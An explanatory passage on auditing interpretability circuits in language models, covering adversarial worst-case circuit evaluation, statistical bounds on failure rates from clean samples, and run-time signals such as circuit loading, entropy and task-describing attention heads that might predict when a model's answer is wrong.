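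These tests are a useful check before an auditor tries a circuit elsewhere. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, which would also happen with too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. They also used each circuit's original experimental setup, so their results don't cover new contexts.

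### Looking for the worst cases

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit and its model disagree most. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the values for ablated edges, and ran three circuits on all one million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ more.

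| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI prompts on which the circuit matches the model worst look ordinary. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". The circuit made this mistake in eight of the ten worst cases. Six of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, although the prompts used eight objects in all. To explain this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit.

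The choice of corrupted prompts probably also contributed to the worst cases, since five of the ten used the same corrupted prompt. The original indirect object identification (IOI) tests paired each prompt with a corrupted version that kept the same place and object. Returning to this pairing lowered the average divergence, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

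An auditor who notices a pattern like the romantic objects should test new contexts that fit it, because a pattern found in ten failures could be a coincidence. Worst cases can also be reassuring, as with the greater-than circuit, whose top answer matched the model's in all ten of them.

A high percentile is more stable than a maximum, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples it takes to bound a high percentile. With 1,049 independent samples, the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Their million pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. They cautiously treat the pairs as 1,000 independent samples.

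More recently, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used proof instead of sampling. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, they use verification software to prove that a network and its circuit, given the same input, produce outputs within a set distance of each other. The proof covers every input in a continuous region around each example. So far they have shown this for image models, where the region contains slightly altered versions of a picture. A new system prompt is more than a slight alteration of the old one, so this kind of guarantee would not cover it.

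### What 300 clean results allow

A clean random sample of 3,000 prompts limits the failure rate to about 1 in 1,000, and a smaller sample allows a higher rate. Suppose the auditor samples 300 contexts independently from real use and the circuit gives the same answer as the model in every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

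p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. The 1% limit holds only if the test detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to about 2%.

Conversations sampled from deployment are not independent when they come from the same customer, because they share a system prompt. Suppose a test uses 300 contexts from only 15 customers, and 5% of all customers have a system prompt that makes the model use a different circuit. The chance that the sample includes none of those customers is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. With 300 separate customers, it would be practically zero.

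The contexts a model encounters in deployment change after the audit as customers rewrite their system prompts, connect new tools and find new uses for the model. Some users also search for inputs that make it misbehave, and if one of them publishes a successful prompt, a context that was absent from the audit sample can become common within days. Sampling more conversations from before the audit would not capture these changes. Auditors can instead repeat the test on recent traffic and check each new conversation for a warning signal.

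### Signals that could be read at run time

Several studies have found that a model's internal activity is related to whether it will succeed on an unfamiliar version of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared whole subtasks. For each one, Sun scored every edge by how much ablating it changed the model's performance, then ranked the edges. A task's circuit stability is the average correlation between the rankings for pairs of subtasks, using the division of the task that gives the lowest average. Because every edge keeps its score, the measure doesn't depend on a cut-off for what belongs in the circuit.

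In Gemma 2 2B, Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. The rankings formed roughly five families, and problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers, which leaves the sum unchanged, could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%. Sun did not alter the circuits to test whether accuracy would change, so the evidence linking circuits to accuracy is correlational.

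Higher stability isn't always better, because a circuit should change when a change to the prompt can alter the answer. Sun added parentheses to logical expressions given to the model phi-1.5. Parentheses make no difference to an expression that contains only "not", yet the model used a significantly different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40%. The circuit also changed for expressions that contain both "not" and "and", where parentheses can change the answer, but accuracy held up better.

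A monitor needs a signal for each individual prompt. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested one in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem had a twin with plus and minus exchanged. They measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer to the problem over its own answer to the twin, on a scale from 0 (its preference when reading the twin) to 1 (its preference when reading the problem). Each MLP unit then got a score, calculated much as EAP scores an edge:

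unit score = (activity on the problem − activity on the twin) × gradient of the preference

The numeric circuit is the 1% of units with the highest average scores on problems in digits. For any new problem, its loading on that circuit is:

loading = sum of the unit scores over the numeric circuit

If a circuit had three units, with changes in activity of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0 and gradients of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the products would give a loading of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.4. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the problem. With a loading of 0.4, copying those units' activity from the problem to the twin should restore about 40% of the preference.

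The models had a median accuracy of 87.4% on problems in digits and did much worse on words:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness, across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

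The last column covers the models in which loading was significantly related to correctness (12 of the 13 in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian). Two random sets of 1% of the units would overlap by only about 0.005, so even a small overlap can be above chance.

When a verbal problem barely engaged the numeric circuit (a low loading), the model's answer was almost always wrong. When it did engage the circuit, the answer was more likely to be right but could still be wrong for other reasons. Low loading therefore predicts failure more reliably than high loading predicts success. This is partly because the verbal problems were hard, and predicting failure on every Italian problem would usually be correct. But the correlations within each language show that loading adds information beyond that.

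To check that the relationship doesn't depend on the gradient approximation, de Varda and colleagues copied the circuit's activity from each problem to its twin. The model was more likely to have solved the problem when this restored more of the preference. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much stronger than for random units.

Entropy, a simpler signal, often predicted correctness better than loading did. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means a less certain prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and loading for 11.0%. The gap was larger in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Loading still added information beyond entropy in all three languages, and it matched or beat two classifiers trained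 to predict correctness from the model's activity.

Entropy is also much easier to compute in a live service. It comes from the model's ordinary run, while loading requires a twin prompt, a second run and a gradient calculation. Swapping plus and minus gives an arithmetic problem its twin, but most real requests have no obvious twin. The reference circuit must come from problems the model can solve. When de Varda and colleagues built one from numeric problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, its loading was nearly useless as a predictor.

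Some attention heads could provide a signal without a twin. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, translated directly into words, describes the task. On a question about Japan's capital, one such head produces "cities". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Davidson and colleagues found far less sharing between the two formats, but they selected heads by their effect on the answer, so the two studies describe different sets of heads.

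Prompts the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and more strongly. On some prompts the model got wrong, amplifying the heads corrected the answer, which is evidence that weak activity was part of the cause. The heads' activity can also show that the model is doing the wrong task. Given the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model has to work out whether to name a product's maker or its country. Ambiguous examples like these weakened the heads for "maker" and strengthened those for "country".

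These heads are only part of the mechanism. Inserting their typical activity into prompts that didn't specify a task recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. A monitor would also need a list of words that describe the task. Such a list is easy to write for naming capitals and harder to write for the hospital's requirement that the model rely on the leaflet when a doctor suggests a different dose. The hospital would have to measure in its own conversations how often the signal stays normal when the model gives a wrong dose.
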